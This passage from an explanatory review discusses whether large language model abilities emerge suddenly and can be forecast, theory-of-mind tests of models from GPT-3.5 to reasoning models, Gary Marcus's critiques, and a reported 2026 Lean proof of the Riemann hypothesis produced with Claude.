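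Scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the wrong options. If a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4 and spreads the rest evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If the remaining 0.6 all goes to one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore has to predict how much probability a larger model will give each wrong option, as well as the right one. The group also found that the Brier score does not restore the lost predictability. This limits the remedy Schaeffer had recommended a year earlier, since a smooth metric can remove a leap from a graph without making the next model's score easy to predict.

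Work since then has reached conflicting conclusions. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the models' prediction error fell. On the rest, performance was erratic, showed no trend, got worse, reversed direction or jumped suddenly. Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. Scores on a test of common sense went up and down in one group's experiments but improved smoothly in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer options.

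A team at Apple was more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a single formula to their accuracy Q on twelve benchmarks:

−log Q = A/C^α,

where C is the training computation and A and α are positive constants for each benchmark. This has the same form as the exact-match score in the mirage paper, with computation in place of size. From the smaller models, the formula predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation, with an average error of about two percentage points. On a set of school mathematics problems, the error was nearly six.

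These results weaken Wei's claim that nobody can forecast exact-match scores, but they don't fully answer it. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because results from lower-scoring models were too noisy. Those excluded models matter most for emergence. The formula can describe how an ability grows once it has begun to show, but researchers can't fit it when all their models still score at chance.

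Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, try to get information from models at that stage. They give a model a worked solution by an expert, who may be a person or a stronger model, and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps. With such measures, they forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in training computation with about half the error of existing methods. This applies the mirage paper's idea of partial credit, but it requires existing solutions to the problems.

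Researchers have not settled the question. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) says that reliably predicting how models will do on particular tasks is still a challenge, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) calls such prediction substantially noisier and less reliable than predicting a model's error on text.

### What the paper means for Marcus's case

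Marcus appears not to have commented publicly on the mirage paper, so its bearing on his position has to be inferred from his writing on other subjects.

The "mirage" paper helps Marcus against claims that a new mental ability has suddenly appeared, such as Kosinski's. Schaeffer and colleagues did not examine false-belief tasks, but Kosinski counted a task as solved only if all six answers were right, which is an exact-match metric. If the six answers were independent, the share of right answers would have to rise only from 86% to 98% for the share of tasks solved to rise from about 40% to 90%. Answers about the same story are surely not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, much of what looked like the arrival of theory of mind could have been a moderate improvement in models that were already getting most of the answers right.

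The same reasoning also weakens Marcus's position, because if the leaps are illusions, the underlying progress with scale is steady, as enthusiasts for scaling had predicted. Marcus had accepted part of this in 2022, when he agreed with Alexander that newer models were more likely to get any given question right. His verdict that GPT-4 was only quantitatively better also fits a smooth curve. But the table above shows that a quantitative improvement can amount to a difference in kind for someone who needs the answer. A model that gets 80% of tokens right fails two thirds of the five-token answers, while one that gets 99% right is nearly always correct. Longer tasks support Marcus's emphasis on reliability, since a model that is right 99% of the time at each step would complete a task of 100 independent steps only 37% of the time.

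The paper does not address whether a model understands anything. A program that memorised more standard plots each year and one that gradually learned to track beliefs could produce the same smooth curve. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that the debate about jumps has used the wrong sense of "emergence". In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if the system has reorganised so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour, as fluid dynamics describes water without following each molecule. The change need not be abrupt. To show emergence in a language model, a researcher would have to find such a reorganisation inside the network, which test scores alone cannot reveal. They add that a calculator is highly capable without being intelligent, and they consider human-like intelligence unproven in language models. Their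 view is close to Marcus's, but it does not depend on whether models improve suddenly or gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues share Marcus's complaint about secrecy. They could run their arithmetic test because OpenAI let the public query GPT-3, but could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, for which other researchers had also claimed emergent abilities. They warned that science suffers when companies withhold models and their outputs.

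Marcus's complaint that nobody could anticipate which problems GPT-4 would solve needs more qualification. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) support him on one point. They argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that no evidence could refute the claim that scaling will unexpectedly produce new abilities, because it does not specify which abilities or when. But OpenAI had made at least one specific forecast. Krajewski and colleagues describe how it used smaller models, with as little as a thousandth of the computation, to predict GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Outsiders could not have made this forecast because they had neither the smaller models nor the necessary training details. A user with one particular problem would also have learned little from a predicted average, since OpenAI reported that on some individual problems, larger models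 did worse than smaller ones before improving.

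## From late 2023 to 2026: stricter tests, stronger models and Marcus's position

Kosinski answered his critics by making his test harder. On reviewers' advice, he revised the stories in June and November 2023 and added true-belief controls, which the first version lacked. The revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski 2024), appeared in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The title no longer mentions emergence, but Kosinski still suggests in the paper that theory of mind may have emerged as models' language skills improved.

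### Kosinski's revised study

Each of the 40 tasks now had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three controls in which the character knows the truth, and reversed versions of all four. In the controls for the story about the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", Sam looks inside before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what is in the bag and she believes it. In the controls for the story about the cat, John watches Mark move it, Mark tells him about the move, or Mark takes the cat out and puts it back in the same place.

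The model had to complete two sentences for each scenario, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. It solved a task only if all 16 completions were right.

GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) had solved 90% of the original tasks. It solved 60% after Kosinski revised the stories and 20% once he added the controls. That final score was below the average three-year-old's. Davinci-002, which had scored 70% in the preprint, fell to 5%. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds, and did better on unexpected-contents tasks (90%) than on unexpected-transfer tasks (60%).

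These figures support much of the critics' case. Much of GPT-3.5's success in February 2023 came from giving the false-belief answer whether or not the character had a false belief, as Ullman's altered stories had suggested. The claim is better supported for GPT-4. In at least 18 of the 20 container tasks, it changed its answer when someone told the character the truth. GPT-3.5 had failed a story of that kind in Ullman's test.

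Strict scoring enlarges the gap between the two models. Suppose the 16 completions were independent and equally hard. A model that solved 20% of the tasks would get about 90% of the completions right, and one that solved 75% would get about 98% right. Completions about the same story are not independent, though, and the ones about facts are probably easier. If the models never made a mistake about the facts, the figures for the eight belief completions would be 82% and 96%.

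There is still a good reason to score this way. A program that always completed the sentence about Sam's belief with the word on the label would be right in the false-belief story and when the label is correct, and wrong when Sam has looked inside or heard from her cousin. If it also got all the facts right, it would score 12 out of 16 on every task about containers without taking account of what Sam knows. Scoring single completions would give it 75%, while Kosinski's rule would give it zero.

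Kosinski also found a correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores on the two kinds of task, and took this as a sign that a single ability lay behind both. This is weak evidence, because the 11 models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and scores on almost any two language tests would correlate strongly over such a range.

He replied to Ullman that a few failures prove little, just as seeing only white swans does not prove that there are no black ones. He also argued that eight altered stories, based on two of the 40 tasks, cannot show how often a model fails. He is right that no set of failures can prove that a model lacks theory of mind, but systematic failures can show that its successes came from something simpler. The results on Ullman's eight stories turned out to be a good predictor of GPT-3.5's performance on 120 proper controls.

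### Why GPT-4 failed with transparent containers

Kosinski offered another explanation for one of Ullman's results. He suggested that GPT-3.5 might have failed the story about the transparent bag because it did not understand transparency, just as a child may fail an intelligence test question that mentions a regatta because the child has never heard of one.

Shapira and colleagues had already tried Ullman's alterations on more of Kosinski's stories. With transparent containers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered only 18.8% correctly. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tried to find which step the models were missing. They took 14 of these stories, spelled out one step at a time, and ran each version 20 times on each model. In the basic version, a woman finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted.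 The model has to say which of the two she loves eating, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She visualises what is inside (instead of recognising it) | not tested | 56% |
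| She recognises what the label says (instead of the contents) | not tested | 27% |

Explaining transparency did not help at all, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion. The last two rows make it unlikely that GPT-4 improved just because the story got longer or mentioned a mental state. Pi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did more than match patterns but failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it.

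The 90% needs some caution, because a story in which the woman recognises the ice cream almost states the answer. GPT-4 could work out what she believed once it was told what she knew, but it could not work out what she knew from what she could see. Many psychologists would count inferring knowledge from sight as part of theory of mind, since Sally's mistake about the ball also depends on what she did not see. GPT-4 usually made this inference in Kosinski's control, where Sam opens the bag and looks inside, so it had learned that looking leads to knowing in some situations but did not apply this to a very similar one.

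### Testing for a theory

Strachan and colleagues (2024) tested models on a wider range of theory-of-mind tasks, collected from earlier work. According to the summary in *Understanding Large Language Models*, GPT-4 matched people on false belief and beat them on irony and other non-literal language. A single memorised plot could not explain success on such different tasks, but the scores do not show how GPT-4 succeeded.

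Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that what makes theory of mind a theory is a single set of principles about how beliefs and desires cause actions. Someone who has such a theory, in their view, can apply it in new settings and can use it both to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions.

In their first, simple scenario, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the actual contents of each container, what Jason believes is in it, and which fruit he likes, and the language model predicts which container he will open. He should choose the box unless he believes it holds only fruit he dislikes. Across all 243 combinations, GPT-4o's predictions most closely matched those of a rule-based model of human reasoning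 that accounts for beliefs, desires and effort. They matched less closely with a model that always picks the nearer container, although that answer is right 85% of the time.

The researchers then moved the same problem to a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and genres replace the fruit. Every situation in one world has an exact counterpart in the other, so a general theory should give matching answers. GPT-4o's predictions of actions correlated at only 0.48 between the two worlds. Its inferences from actions correlated at 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires. It was also inconsistent within each world. When given the beliefs or desires it had inferred from an action, it did not reliably predict the same action.

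The comparison between worlds is not decisive, because waiting 85 more minutes for a film may put people off more than walking 50 steps, and Muchovej and colleagues do not report how closely people's own answers would match. The inconsistency within a single world is harder to explain away, because there the model is compared only with itself. Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, in November 2024, and acknowledge that later ones might do better.

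### Reasoning models

By then, companies had begun to release reasoning models. Developers train these language models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, and the models learn to work through a problem at length before answering. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested four of them: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. The models might have trained on Ullman's paper, as he had expected, so the researchers wrote new stories based on his principles.

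The reasoning models solved most of the new stories. Claude was the only one whose reasoning the researchers could switch off. It got full marks on five of the seven alterations with reasoning on, and 70% on the same five with it off. In one of them, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes, then corrected itself when asked why.

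No model passed the other two alterations. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while he is away. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and, following the usual plot of that task, answered that he would look on the chest. GPT-3.5 had made the same mistake with the cat. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people solve the problem by picturing the room, which a language model cannot easily do.

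The stories may also be at fault. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room, but the new story stops as Adu comes in, so a reader could reasonably think that Adu heads for the chest before he notices the suitcase. The researchers did not test the stories on people to check this. They also wrote a version of Ullman's most revealing question, about the person who moved the object, but report no scores for it.

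A larger set of results is more concerning. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, including some on a reworded collection of Sally–Anne stories with true-belief controls. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 38.5% | 80.5% |
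| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became nearly perfect on false-belief tests and much worse on true-belief tests, while its average stayed at about 64%. It seems to have become more likely to answer as if the character were mistaken, a bias that true-belief controls are designed to detect. In contrast, o1 improved slightly on true-belief tests with more effort. Still, o3-mini's results fit poorly with De Haan and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning mainly makes models more robust.

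Answering questions about what others believe is also different from acting on that information. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents must cooperate in a simulated environment, found that several models did much better on direct questions about what others know than on tasks that required acting on it. An agent can also fail such a task because it plans poorly, so the gap does not measure theory of mind alone.

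The models in De Haan's experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The results show what went wrong with the models tested, but we can't infer from them how the best models of late 2026 would do on the same stories.

### Marcus on benchmarks and general intelligence

Marcus's examples have also gone out of date. In 2022 Alexander complained that the next model could always handle his examples. In February 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made the more serious criticism that Marcus named tasks as beyond AI when AI could already do them.

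In 2026 Marcus put more weight on an argument that does not depend on particular failures. After four academics argued in Nature that AI already has human-level intelligence, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this confuses high benchmark scores with general intelligence. In their account, AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. Companies now have strong financial reasons to train models on benchmarks or similar material, so a high score may not carry over to slightly different conditions.

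They also argued that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists once trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from those without, and the pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not think this shows abstract or flexible reasoning. They also cite a study in which language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, however, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts.

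This is Ullman's argument about theory of mind, applied to intelligence in general, and it has the same weakness if it means that no behaviour could ever count as evidence. Marcus and his co-authors avoid that weakness by naming behaviour they expect of a general intelligence, such as coping with novelty and pursuing long tasks without constant human help, but they do not say how much of it would be enough.

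The essay also discussed mathematics, where language models had by then solved some of the open problems left by Paul Erdős. It argued that the models had mostly searched through and recombined known techniques, and that some Erdős problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them.

In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus 2026), written on 13 November, Marcus predicted that the AI investment boom would soon end and repeated that language models were unreliable and poor at following instructions. He admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he had expected. A week later, news from mathematics presented a much harder case for him than the Erdős problems had.

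### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean community verified it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the news under the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson 2026). The title makes ironic use of "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase for language models that merely recombine text.

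Memorisation cannot explain this result, because there was no proof to memorise and Lean rejects arguments that only resemble a proof. The problem had not stayed open for lack of attention either. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers it reasonable to ask whether AI had been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but notes that people had named this one in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

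Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" two days later in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus 2026), but gave several reasons for not treating it as a step to AGI. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought that current AI could not have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean, which he described as a special-purpose symbolic system, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine, business and robotics have no comparable library, and usually no program can check whether an answer in those fields is right. He compared the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, an astonishing feat that did not carry over to much else.

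One of Marcus's complaints, that the result was 250,000 pages long and hardly elegant, was mistaken. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, that was the length of Alpöge's abandoned attempt at a version people could read. By 26 November, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean proof to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*.

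The comparison with Deep Blue is also too strong. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that also writes programs and answers questions about stories. Mathematics may be special because software can check each step. When Lean rejects a step, the model can try again, which lets it recover from errors that would ruin an argument elsewhere. Marcus said he had predicted in 2024 that such methods would help more in mathematics than in other fields, and reasoning models' uneven results on stories about beliefs are consistent with that.

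The proof is therefore strong evidence that a language model can generalise far beyond its training text, at least where its work can be checked. It undermines the broad claim that these models only fit new words into familiar patterns. It is much weaker evidence about theory of mind. Following a formal argument does not require working out what Adu will notice when he walks into a room, and no program can certify an answer to that question. Claude could be superb at formal argument and still make elementary mistakes about what people notice. The proof also does not meet the test Marcus set in 2022, which was about characters in novels and films.

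It also leaves open whether scaling was responsible. Marcus had warned Alexander that both sides could claim victory if a later system combined a language model with symbolic software, and that is roughly what happened. Lean can check a proof and fill in small steps, but it cannot devise a strategy for the Riemann hypothesis, so most of the credit for finding the proof belongs to Claude and Alpöge. But Claude differs from GPT-3 in more than size, because it was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

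The amount of computation a model uses while working on a problem also matters. Conover (2026) reported in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that in September OpenAI had put thousands of agents on the question of whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. To isolate the effect of scale, someone would have to give smaller models the same training, tools, computing time and human help, and nobody has published such a comparison.

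The result bears on whether anyone can predict new abilities. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters a week earlier still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035. Schaeffer had said in 2023 that we should be able to see AGI coming. Claude's progress in mathematics may well have followed a smooth curve, but that did not enable forecasters to predict when this problem would be solved.
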